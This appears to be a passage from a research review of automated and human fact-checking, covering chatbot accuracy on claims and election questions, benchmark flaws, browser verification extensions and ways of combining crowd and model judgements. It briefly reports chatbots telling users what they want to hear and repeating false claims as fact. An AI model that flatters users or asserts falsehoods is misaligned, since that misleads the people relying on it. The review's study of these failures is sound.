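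Newer models may gain less from search. *WildSEEK* (2026) found that switching on search did not meaningfully improve the factual accuracy of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it reduced some other failures, such as telling users what they want to hear. Its questions were general requests for information. Search probably helps most when someone has already published the answer and the model doesn't know it, as was often the case with the PolitiFact claims.

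Posts on X are harder to check. In the first version of *@Grok Is This True?*, the Grok account on X agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of ratings and the Perplexity account on 57.7%, compared with 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. Versions of Grok accessed through its API agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' own. Grok-3 also came close to the fact-checkers in the paper's later version. The Grok and Perplexity accounts agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, while on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

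Grok usually answers within seconds and seldom refuses. Wack and Warren examined its answers on 24,439 posts from January and February 2026 and found that it gave no verdict on 2.1% of them and a mixed verdict on 20.0%. They also had Perplexity's Sonar model judge a sample. Among the posts Sonar could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Sonar also rated as accurate 100 of 167 posts that had received mixed verdicts from Grok, so many such posts may be true. Models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

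Users can't easily check Grok's answers, because only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

### Finding the evidence and reading it

A wrong verdict may come from a failed search or from a misreading of good evidence, and the remedies differ. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* separates the two by tracking the reference evidence from search to verdict for 293 claims. The researchers first had a small open model search at most a few dozen passages, so that it could hardly miss the evidence. A single search found all the reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

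The software still returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that were supported or refuted according to the answer key. It had all the evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of these 33, and on the other 18 it reached a verdict but the program's validation rules overturned it.

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found a sentence that contradicted this and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule requires at least one supporting passage for that verdict, so the program changed it to "not enough information". In a hybrid system, this change would have sent the claim to a human reviewer instead of giving it a wrong label. But the rules also overturned correct verdicts, and they lowered accuracy on the AVeriTeC claims by six points, to 65.0%.

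The researchers then replaced the small stores with about 20 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, full collections of archived web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the more elaborate search procedures recovered the loss. For this model, searching a realistic amount of material reduced accuracy more than the validation rules did.

People may be able to help by writing the search questions. Akhtar and colleagues report a comparison on 20 AVeriTeC claims in which searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6, searching with machine-written questions for 9, and searching with questions from human annotators for 16. The sample is tiny, and the machine-written questions date from 2023, so current LLMs may have narrowed the gap.

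An automated checker with good search and sound reasoning can still reach the wrong verdict if the pages it relies on are false. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, altered key details in the passages most relevant to each claim. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in English fell from 80.0% to 22.1% with the milder alterations and to 16.8% with the stronger ones. Deleting relevant sentences did less harm, with accuracy at 55.8% in the milder version. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a larger one might notice more of the contradictions.

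### News and outdated answers

In the first days of a story, false reports may be almost the only pages available. In June 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked 11 chatbots whether flight data showed that China had sent military aid to Iran by cargo plane. The false claim was six days old, and six of the chatbots repeated it as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X also rated it true.

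The accepted verdict on a claim sometimes changes. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, note that Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, then allowed them again from 27 May 2021. A model that had learned of the change could give today's verdict without being able to judge what was known in 2020.

Voting questions are a good test of timeliness because the answers are public but change often. Procedures differ between states, and often between counties, and can change between elections, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026, for NPR) reports on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14% of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one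 in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

An earlier test, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, found much higher error rates in early 2024. Testers judged nearly half of Claude's answers inaccurate, and more than 60% of those from Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral. GPT-4 did best. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the improvement.

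A chatbot can limit the harm from an outdated answer by sending voters to the official source. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 chatbot answers from autumn 2025 and the following winter, and found that fewer than half pointed voters to their state's election website.

### Languages, topics, images and video

The sharpest language differences come from Shah's study, which gave two small models evidence from fact-checking articles in four languages.

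| Language of claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, machine-translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, machine-translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Translation clearly helped, especially with Llama. However, most of the claims were false and none had "supported" as the right answer, so these percentages largely show how often a model answered "refuted". They don't measure how often it would wrongly reject a true claim in Greek or Romanian.

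Claims about numbers were the hardest type in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest. Entrants averaged 16% on them, compared with 30% on claims about events or the properties of things. The winner scored 17% on the numerical claims and 40% on the event and property claims.

*NewsBench* put more than 3,100 questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The share of individual statements that were wrong could be much lower. If each answer makes 20 statements and each statement independently has a 2.2% chance of being false, about 36% of answers will contain an error.

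Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of online misinformation claims include images or other media. In their test set, fact-checkers had used reverse image search on 67% of the claims. A single search engine sometimes found no relevant page, so Cao and colleagues recommend using several. The best system did about as well on claims about the image itself (57%) as on claims about events (54%).

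*AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) describes a simpler system that sends GPT-5.1 one query per claim and runs one reverse search per image. It came third with 35% and cost much less to run than systems that query the model repeatedly. As in the text contests, nearly every system scored close to zero when the evidence was insufficient or conflicting.

There is much less evidence on video, since AVerImaTeC contains only still images. DFRLab found that Grok struggled with fact-checking during the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, when AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled war videos were circulating. Indicator considers Grok's assessments right more often than wrong overall, but strongly advises against trusting any single assessment of conflict imagery or fast-moving news. Requests to authenticate an image or video made up only about 5% of the answered queries in Wack and Warren's data, so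 Grok's overall record could look good even if it handled these requests badly.

### Why scores can be too high

Many test claims already have a published verdict that a search engine can find. In DeVerna and colleagues' tests without the curated database, 46% of the checks by GPT-4o with search included a link to the PolitiFact article that supplied the reference answer, as did 44% of those by GPT-4o mini. For this reason, the organisers of AVerImaTeC excluded fact-checking sites from the evidence they supplied.

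Systems still have an advantage after those sites are removed. AVeriTeC built its evidence collections partly by searching with the reference questions and answers, and then added the reference pages themselves. A system in the contest therefore searched a collection certain to contain the answer, whereas the open web might not contain it.

AVeriTeC's rules forbid using evidence published after the claim, but Lu and Setiawan found that 18.8% of the evidence they could date reliably was newer than the claim. Accuracy was 84.4% with all the evidence and 78.2% with only the evidence they could show was available when the claim was made. They attribute about half of the difference to hindsight, and much of the rest probably came from having fewer pages.

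A model may judge a claim correctly because its training data included the outcome. Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B claims without any evidence, and it accepted 42% of the true ones. When they hid the names of people, places and organisations, this fell to 13%. Hiding names makes any claim harder to judge, but an older model whose training data could not have included the outcomes showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that Qwen3-14B relied at least partly on memorised outcomes. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because most of the claims were false and it continued to reject them. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 67.9%.

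About 72% of the claims in the 2025 AVeriTeC test set are refuted. Because of the base-rate effect described earlier, a checker's precision will be much higher on that set, or on a balanced one, than on a platform where misleading posts are rare. A test may also understate the checker's error rate on acceptable posts. If the true items are routine facts that nobody doubts, the checker will seldom flag them, but a platform also has satire and true stories that sound implausible.

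Selecting claims on which annotators agree also makes tests easier. For AVeriTeC's 2025 test set, one annotator gathered evidence and reached a verdict, and a second judged the claim from that evidence alone. If they disagreed, two more people repeated the process, and the organisers discarded the claim if those two also disagreed. This produces a cleaner answer key, but it removes claims on which reasonable people differ.

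### Why scores can be too low

Keeping disputed posts understates Grok's accuracy, because some of the answers counted as errors must be ones that another fact-checker would have agreed with. PolitiFact's six-point scale adds to the problem, because a model gets no credit for answering "mostly true" instead of "half true", even though both ratings mean that the claim is partly right.

Results can also depend on how researchers access a model. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested three Gemini models (including 3.1 Pro), ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through their developer interfaces, and found chatbots repeating false claims about AI-generated images, wars and the royal family. After Full Fact contacted Google, the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. Grok's developer versions did better than its public account on X, so results from one route are a poor guide to results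 from the other.

Most of the large comparisons with human verdicts used models that are now old. The newest models in DeVerna and colleagues' study date from March 2025. The fact-checking company Lenz has compared much newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.5, on claims that users submitted. But it had no human verdicts for those claims, so it could measure how often the models disagreed but could not determine which of them was right.

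## Browser tools for professionals and ordinary readers

A browser extension is a small program that adds information or tools to the web pages a person visits. Professionals use extensions to investigate posts they already suspect, while ordinary readers may need one to alert them that a post is suspect. The table groups the main kinds of extension by what they show.

| What the tool shows | Example | Who judges | What the user has to do |
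|---|---|---|---|
| A rating of the whole site | NewsGuard | The company's journalists | Notice the label |
| Assessments of single pages | Trustnet | People the user follows or trusts | Choose those people and, ideally, contribute |
| Evidence about an image or video | Verification Plugin | The user | Run the tools and interpret the results |
| A verdict on a claim | Aletheia | An LLM | Submit the claim |

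Forensic tools belong to manual checking and LLM verdicts to automated checking. Site ratings are harder to classify because people rate the site without checking the individual article.

### Checking a video with the Verification Plugin

The InVID-WeVerify Verification Plugin is a free extension that the news agency AFP launched in 2017 and has developed through several EU-funded projects. *The InVID Plug-in* (Teyssou, Leung and colleagues, 2017) describes an early success, in which journalists used the plugin to discover that a video supposedly showing a casino robbery in Manila in June 2017 was of a casino robbery in Suriname in December 2011.

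A checker with a video like this could take the following steps, based on that presentation and on Amnesty International's *How to* (2019), a guide for human rights investigators:

1. Paste the video's address into the plugin. It displays the upload date, the date the channel was created and any places named in the description. It also picks out comments containing words such as "fake" or "lies", because viewers may already have recognised the footage.
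2. Extract the key frames. The software groups successive frames that look alike into short segments and selects one frame to represent each segment.
3. Run a reverse image search on the key frames with several engines, such as Google, Yandex, Bing and TinEye. A copy from 2011 proves that the video cannot show a robbery in 2017. Finding no earlier copy proves little, because the search engines may have missed it.
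4. Magnify details such as signs, number plates and military insignia. Journalists did this with a photograph of a jet that a French presidential candidate had supposedly used, and found a US registration.
5. Read the metadata, which may include the date of creation and the coordinates. This works best with the original file, since social networks often remove metadata when people upload something.
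6. Apply forensic filters to any frame that looks altered. Some of them reveal areas where the image compression is inconsistent, a possible sign that someone has pasted something in. Amnesty International does not recommend these filters to beginners.

The forensic filters would not have helped with the casino video or the flood photograph, because both were genuine and only their captions were false. False context is the most common image manipulation in fact-checkers' archives, so the reverse image search will often be the most useful step.

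The plugin mainly saves clerical work. Without it, a checker has to pause the video, take screenshots and upload each one to a search engine. MediaShift (2017) listed this among the tasks the developers wanted to automate. The checker still has to judge whether two images show the same place, such as a casino lobby.

According to the Chrome Web Store, the April 2026 version of the browser extension *Fake news debunker InVID WeVerify VeraAI* offers registered users test versions of a detector for AI-generated images and another for cloned voices. Some functions are open only to fact-checkers, journalists and researchers, partly to prevent misuse and partly because they need a lot of computing power.

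### The Verification Assistant

The plugin's tools are useful only to people who know which one to choose. The Verification Assistant, a newer part of the plugin, tries to solve this by running many checks at once. Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*. The user submits the address of an article or post, and the Assistant extracts the text, images, videos and links. It then does several things in parallel:

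- It searches databases of earlier fact-checks for similar text and images.
- It warns the user if the site, or an account or site that the page links to, is on a list of unreliable sources.
- It recommends suitable tools for each image or video.
- It highlights sentences that seem subjective, manipulative or machine-written.

The search for earlier fact-checks would probably be most useful for the flood photograph. An image match could find an old debunk even if the new caption is in another language. One of the two text searches uses only the first 100 characters, to avoid distant matches, so it could miss a false claim at the end of a caption.

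The highlighted sentences are weaker evidence. The classifiers can miss a false sentence such as "Our central station is under a metre of water this morning", because it is neither subjective nor manipulative and a person probably wrote it. The classifier for subjective sentences has an F1 score of 0.78 out of 1 in English. The one for 23 persuasion techniques, such as attacks on someone's reputation, averages 0.24 across the techniques in nine languages. With a score that low, a fact-checker would have to treat each highlight as a hint to reread the sentence.

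Milner and colleagues surveyed 72 people at Global Fact 12, a conference for fact-checkers. Overall satisfaction with the Assistant was 3.56 out of 5, and 61% of respondents said they used the tool often or very often. The researchers also held sessions in which professionals tried to verify a supplied item, and added explanations of the classifiers as a result. The survey and sessions measured how useful professionals found the Assistant, but neither compared the accuracy of verdicts reached with and without it.

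Logs from 2025 show that the Assistant failed to extract the page's content in 30.82% of requests, either because the address was wrong or because the site blocked access. Social networks often change their structure and restrict access, so the extraction tool will need continual repair. The Assistant's page also received only 18,106 requests that year, although use was growing. The plugin as a whole had more than 160,000 users a week in early 2026, according to DW's *Completing vera.ai*, so most of them evidently use its other tools.

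### How much time the tools save

Teyssou and colleagues concluded from real-life use that the plugin can speed up video verification, but gave no figures. *aedFaCT* (2023) describes another extension, which finds expert opinions relevant to a scientific news story. Three of the paper's co-authors, who had not helped to design or build the tool, tried it on 20 health articles, and all found it faster than their usual methods.

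A fair trial of a browser tool would give professionals a mix of true and false items, assign the tool at random, and record the time taken and the verdict. Even a large saving in search time might make little difference to the total checking time. If a check takes three hours and the fact-checker spends two of them waiting for a railway operator to call back, a tool that halves the remaining hour shortens the check by only 17%.

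Searching for earlier checks could save much more work, because a match may make a new investigation unnecessary. But this only helps if someone has already checked the claim and the search finds that check. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) tested Google Fact Check, a search engine for published fact-checks, on 1,000 false claims about COVID-19 and got results for 15.8% of them. Different wordings of the same claim often produced different results, so the search probably missed some relevant fact-checks that were in the archive.

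### The NewsGuard trial

Site ratings require much less of the user than forensic tools do. NewsGuard's journalists score each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether it repeatedly publishes false content and whether it corrects its errors. NewsGuard's browser extension places a green shield beside links to sites that score at least 60 and a red one beside links to lower-scoring sites. The shields appear in search results and social media feeds, so readers can see them before opening an article.

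Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested the NewsGuard extension in the United States in the summer of 2020. After asking people whether they would be willing to install an extension, they encouraged a random group to install NewsGuard, which was free until 1 July, and compared this group with the rest. 3,337 people completed two surveys about three weeks apart. The researchers also had records of the sites that 968 people visited on their computers.

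An automatic check confirmed that 95% of the encouraged group had the extension running at the start, and 80% passed both that check and another in the last week. (The article also gives an installation rate of 57% for members of this group who completed both surveys, which is hard to reconcile with the 95%.)

The researchers found no average change in the share or number of visits to unreliable sites, or in the average reliability score of the news people read. They also asked people to judge ten widely circulated statements about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, six of them false. The shields had no detectable effect on belief in the false or the true statements. Trust in the media did not change either.

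These null results are informative because the trial was large enough to detect effects of about 9% of a standard deviation in browsing and 6.5% in attitudes, and researchers often treat anything below 20% as negligible. Uncertainty about installation rates changes little. If only 57% of the group installed the extension, an average effect of 9% across the whole group would mean about 16% among installers, which is still below 20%.

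One reason for the null result is that most participants had little room to improve. More than 65% had not visited any unreliable sites in the two to three weeks before the trial, and the average reliability score of the news people read was already 87.6. Participants may also have seen few shields, because the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages and the extension did not work on phones at the time.

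Aslett and colleagues also looked separately at the tenth of participants who had been reading the least reliable news, the group such a tool most needs to reach. Their average reliability score rose by an estimated 5.4% while the shields were working and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the shields stopped. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and a tenth of 968 is only about 97 people, divided between the two groups. The larger gain after 1 July could mean that people had learned which sites to avoid, or it could be chance, since comparisons in groups this small vary a lot.

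In the second survey, 94% of respondents who had installed the NewsGuard extension were neutral or positive about it, and 41% said they liked it. A study that only asked for opinions would have made the extension look more successful than it was.

Site ratings also apply to a whole publisher, so they can mislead readers when a reliable newspaper publishes a false story or an unreliable site publishes a true one. The problem is worse on social media, where one domain hosts everybody's posts. NewsGuard gives sites with user-generated content, such as YouTube, a grey shield, which would not warn anyone about the flood photograph.

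### Assessments from people the user trusts

Trustnet is a browser extension that lets users mark individual pages as accurate or inaccurate, give their reasons and choose whose assessments they want to see. When a user visits a page that their chosen people have assessed, a panel opens in green if they judged it accurate, red if they judged it inaccurate and orange if they disagreed. The extension also marks links to assessed pages and fades the ones that lead to inaccurate pages. It works without the platform's cooperation.

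In *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation*, Jahanbakhsh and Karger (2024) asked 32 people to use the extension for two weeks and assess two items a day. Participants submitted 641 assessments, about 72% of the number requested.

Users liked reading other people's reasons but had doubts about the tool. On average, they rated how useful it would be if many people adopted it at 2.57 out of 5, and later rated the usefulness of seeing assessments directly on the page at 2.84. Nine people worried about abuse, such as biased assessors or coordinated attacks on an author. Eight thought writing or reading assessments took too much time.

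The study was a poor test of trust between friends because the researchers tried and failed to recruit participants' acquaintances. They had every participant follow all the others, so participants mostly saw assessments from strangers. This may explain some of the worry about biased assessors, whom a normal user could choose not to follow.

People often gave sensible reasons, such as whether an article separated fact from opinion, whether its sources were credible and whether it gave enough detail about its data. But one user dismissed a study as flawed because the group behind it promotes LGBTQ rights. Under Trustnet's rules, that judgement would reach everyone who followed this user. The researchers analysed the reasons and asked for opinions, but did not measure whether the assessments changed what people believed.

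Trustnet also ties each assessment to a web address. If one user marks the flood photograph as misleading and someone else uploads it again, the new post has a new address and no warning. A system with few users will therefore leave most copies unmarked, which gives new users little reason to join.

### Leaving the page to check it

Readers can also check an unfamiliar page with only a second browser tab, by leaving the page early to find out what other sources say about it. This is called lateral reading. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. The historians and students often stayed on the site and put too much weight on features such as official-looking logos. The fact-checkers left quickly and reached better-supported conclusions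 in a fraction of the time.

People can learn to judge the credibility of online content, at least in a classroom. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues compared 271 high school students who received six 50-minute lessons with 228 similar students who had their usual classes. The students who took the lessons improved more at judging credibility. However, the makers of a browser extension can't require users to take six lessons, as a school can.

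In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) ran two online experiments with 5,387 participants, some of whom saw a pop-up advising them to look at other websites and beyond the first search results. The pop-up led more people to use these techniques, but improved their accuracy only when they did not know the source. Paying people for correct answers improved accuracy overall. This suggests that some readers know how to check but don't normally find it worth the trouble.

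Searching online can also make people more likely to believe misinformation. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), which Kevin Aslett also led, reports five experiments on searching online to evaluate news articles. In the first, participants encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false article as true than those who were not. The effect also appeared with articles several months old, so a shortage of fact-checks in the first few days after publication cannot fully explain it.

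In the fifth experiment, the researchers used a custom browser extension to record the search results people saw. The increase in belief was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. False stories often use distinctive phrases that reliable publishers have no reason to repeat, so a search for the headline may find mainly other sites carrying the same story. Readers can mistake these copies for independent confirmation.

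These results are compatible with the benefits of lateral reading, because the people in the two sets of studies did different things. A lateral reader asks who runs the site and what others say about it. Someone who pastes the caption of the flood photograph into a search box might find 20 other posts with the same caption. Searching for the photograph itself, or for the railway operator's service updates, would be much more informative. Telling readers to "do their own research" could therefore backfire unless they also learn what to search for and how to judge the results.

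The search experiments took place before search engines began putting AI-written answers above their results. Readers might learn from such an answer that no reliable source has reported the story, or they might get a more convincing summary of the same bad pages. How often each happens now matters at least as much as how the links are ranked.

### LLM verdicts on request

Aletheia, an extension by Sallami and Aïmeur (2026), does the searching for the reader. Once the user submits a claim, it follows the usual steps of automated checking, using GPT-4 and the top ten Google results. It discards results from 1,044 sites listed as unreliable, judges each remaining page separately and combines these judgements into a verdict of "real", "fake" or "not enough information", with an explanation and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

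If the score is below 50 or there is not enough information, the software writes a new query and tries again. After three rounds, it stops and gives the user the latest verdict, however low its confidence. Unlike the deferral thresholds described earlier, this threshold never sends a case to a human reviewer.

On 744 news items with PolitiFact verdicts, Aletheia had an F1 score of 0.85 for real items and 0.83 for fake ones. Without search, the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.55. Additional rounds of searching helped less, raising the score from about 0.78 after one round to 0.85 after three. Each check took 8 to 17 seconds.

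These scores are probably higher than they would be for new claims because the filter, as Sallami and Aïmeur describe it, leaves PolitiFact's published verdicts in the search results. Their scores on the LIAR benchmark contain an error. They report an F1 score of 0.83 for fake claims, with precision of 0.84 and recall of 0.87, but an F1 score can't be lower than both precision and recall.

In the user study, 250 people watched a video explaining Aletheia and then rated it. They rated the verdict tool 4.00 out of 5 on average, and the statement that its explanations helped them understand why it had flagged an item scored 4.10. Aletheia scored 83.4 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. The participants came from the researchers' own group and online survey platforms, and most were under 35.

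None of these questions tested whether people became better at telling true news from false. A persuasive explanation would probably earn a high rating even if the verdict was wrong. In the headline experiment described earlier, even a fairly accurate LLM did not improve people's judgement. NewsGuard's users also had a fairly good opinion of it, although it had no measurable effect on the average person. Aletheia's ratings are therefore evidence that people might be willing to use it, but they provide little evidence of its effect on beliefs.

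The evidence for Aletheia is better than for most similar tools. Sallami and Aïmeur compared Aletheia with 11 earlier extensions and found published user studies for only two, with 27 and 16 participants.

Some LLM extensions leave the verdict to the reader. Skeptik (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2025) highlights sentences in news articles that may contain a logical fallacy and explains why. One of the paper's examples is the argument that global warming saves lives because deaths from extreme weather in the United States have fallen by more than 98% in a century. A tool that checked only the statistic might approve the sentence, even though the conclusion does not follow from the statistic. Skeptik words its explanations tentatively, with phrases such as "This may be an example of".

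### How readers split the work with AI

Readers who have both an AI checker and manual tools must decide how much to rely on each. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, observed 22 people making this choice. The researchers wrote an article about the film industry based on a dataset of 1,724 films and gave participants an extension with four tools: an automatic claim checker, an AI chat, a table of the data and a chart builder.

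Fifteen participants began by letting the AI find claims worth checking, while seven looked for claims themselves first. To verify claims, nine usually asked the AI first and then confirmed its answer by hand, six started by hand and used the AI as a supplement, and four did both at the same time. Many switched between these approaches. One participant stopped using the automatic checker for the rest of the session after it got a claim wrong.

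Participants checked the AI mainly with charts. They used the chart builder on 67% of the claims they investigated, and opened it 55 times after the automatic checker had finished. People who found charts difficult had to depend on AI tools they trusted less.

The researchers had planted six claims with known answers. The table shows how often the automatic checker and the participants were right, counting each time a participant gave a verdict on one of these claims.

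| Correct answer | Automatic checker | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Unverifiable | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Total | 56 of 79 (71%) | 60 of 79 (76%) |

Participants had access to the AI's verdicts, so the last column shows the combined performance of people and software. Together they got four more of the 79 verdicts right than the software alone, too few to show that human involvement improved accuracy. No group worked without the AI, so the study also cannot show whether the AI helped participants.

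Most of the errors in both columns involved a claim that began with a correct statistic, that dramas have the highest average rating, and concluded that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. A chart of average ratings would make the whole claim look right. Participants' average confidence was 6.3 out of 7 in their "misleading" verdicts and 6.6 in their "verified" verdicts, so they seldom realised when they had missed something.

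Some of these errors may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. However, people could have made the same mistake on their own, since the wording is misleading. A study could separate the two explanations by giving some participants a wrong AI verdict and others no verdict.

The automatic checker used GPT-4.1, and newer models would probably do better on the misleading claims. The participants were also unusually well equipped, since they came from universities, used AI almost daily and were comfortable with charts. The researchers had given them the right dataset, which ordinary readers of a news article would first have to find.

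### Reach, effort and self-selection

The FYI sessions lasted 24 minutes on average and produced six verdicts, about one every four minutes. That is quick for a fact-checker but slow for someone scrolling through a feed. Spending that long is reasonable for a claim that matters to the reader, such as one about a medicine they take, but impractical for every post they see.

Scrutinizer partly automates the checking of statistical claims. Its software proposes database queries, and experts correct them. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues cite it as cutting verification time by more than half. It was designed for organisations that check many such claims, whose staff have the expertise and a reason to use it.

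For ordinary readers, the number of people who use a tool may matter more than its accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people see the flood photograph and 5% of them have an extension that checks claims on request. If a fifth of those 50 people doubt the caption enough to ask, and the tool is right 85% of the time, only eight or nine people get a correct verdict. Perfect accuracy would raise this to ten. If the extension checked every post automatically, about 42 people could get a correct verdict, but there would also be many more false positives.

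Partnerships can make browser tools available to more people. Aslett and colleagues reported in 2022 that NewsGuard was free to 30 million customers of the British telecoms company BT and bundled with Microsoft's Edge browser. But people with access to a tool may never turn it on, whereas the trial's participants had at least agreed to install an extension.

People who install such a tool voluntarily are likely to be more careful readers than average. In the NewsGuard trial, those who installed the extension and kept it had slightly higher digital literacy than those who did not, although among people with browsing records, those who kept it had been reading slightly more unreliable news. However, the researchers had encouraged them to install it. Without encouragement, the people in the lowest tenth, who may have had the most to gain, would probably be among the least likely to look for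 it.

Professionals are a more promising market than ordinary readers because checking is their job and they know when they need help. The Verification Plugin's weekly use shows that many people find it worth returning to, but not how many of them are professionals. Ordinary readers are most likely to see a label that appears automatically, but in the one large trial such labels changed little on average. Tools that give more specific help require more of readers, who must first suspect a post and then ask about it.

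## Experiments that combine machine and human judgements

An organisation that has both software and people can combine their judgements of a claim in three main ways. With the flood photograph, they would work like this:

- Advice: the software rates the caption false, and a person sees this rating before making the final decision.
- Averaging or voting: the software and several people judge the caption separately, and a formula combines their answers.
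- Routing: the software decides the posts it is confident about and passes the rest to people, as in the deferral rules described earlier.

To find out whether combining people and AI is worthwhile, researchers have to test people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many studies only compare people with and without AI help. Such a study may show that the AI helps people, even if the AI would have done better alone.

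### Averaging helps only when errors differ

Suppose software and a crowd each score four posts from 0 to 100 for how likely the posts are to mislead, and the platform labels any post whose two scores average above 50. Two possible crowds, A and B, are equally accurate, but only B makes the same mistakes as the software.

| Post | Software | Crowd A | Average with A | Crowd B | Average with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
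| Misleading | 90 | 40 (wrong) | 65 | 80 | 85 |
| Misleading | 30 (wrong) | 80 | 55 | 40 (wrong) | 35 (wrong) |
| Acceptable | 60 (wrong) | 10 | 35 | 60 (wrong) | 60 (wrong) |
| Acceptable | 20 | 60 (wrong) | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Correct | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Averaging the software's scores with crowd A's corrects every mistake, while averaging them with crowd B's corrects none. Averaging can still fail when the software and the crowd make different errors. If the software had scored the second misleading post 10 instead of 30, the average with crowd A would have been 45 and the platform would have missed the post.

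People's errors seem to differ from software's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared 416 online raters with two AI models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, on 3,957 items. These included factual questions and tasks such as spotting deceptive or unsafe AI behaviour. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. A platform that already uses one model may therefore learn more by adding people than by adding a second model.

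### How many ordinary people match a fact-checker

A crowd can be fairly accurate even if its members are not. Allen and colleagues had three fact-checkers research 207 articles and paid 1,128 Americans to rate 20 of the articles each. Half of the Americans saw only the headline and opening lines, and the other half also saw the publisher's web domain. The researchers averaged the ratings of politically balanced groups of different sizes.

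The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. Groups of 8 people who saw the publisher reached a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and groups of 12 who did not see it reached 0.57. Neither figure was significantly below 0.62. Groups of 22 who saw the publisher reached 0.66, and performance improved little beyond about 26 people.

This comparison favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than the ratings of any one of them. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the three as much as they agreed with one another, that person's ratings would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. A crowd of 22 therefore comes close to a professional but probably doesn't surpass one.

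Groups of 26 classified 82.6% of articles correctly when the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74.2% when they were not. Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article, whereas each fact-checker in the search experiments described earlier received $10 per article.

Allen and colleagues assigned the articles at random, which makes it hard for a group to coordinate its ratings. Volunteers who choose what to rate could coordinate more easily. Facebook supplied the articles and did not fully explain how it had selected them.

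Crowds may judge misinformation better when they have evidence. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) found that evidence also reduced partisan bias. In the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, however, searching made people more likely to believe false articles, so the quality of what people find probably matters a great deal.

### Adding software's votes to a crowd's

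*Combining Large Language Models and Crowdsourcing for Hybrid Human-AI Misinformation Detection* (Zeng, La Barbera and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to combine machine and human judgements. The researchers selected 120 political statements from 2022, 20 for each of PolitiFact's six ratings, and had ten online workers rate each one. They also trained three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) on other PolitiFact statements. Although the paper calls these models LLMs, they are older classifiers that judged each statement from its wording, without searching for evidence.

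The researchers tried seven rules for combining the 13 judgements. The table shows how many of the 120 statements each rule classified correctly as true or false. On their own, the models got 84 right and the crowd 98.

| Rule | How it works | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hard voting | The most common answer wins | 95 |
| Mean | Averages the ratings | 95 |
| Median | Takes the middle rating | 95 |
| Soft voting | Weights each answer by a measure of confidence | 92 |
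| Model First | Turns the crowd's answers into one vote, then combines it with the models' votes | 93 |
| Worker First | Turns the models' answers into one vote, then adds it to the workers' votes | 96 |
| Meta Vote | Forms every possible subgroup of voters, then takes a majority of the subgroups' decisions | 105 |

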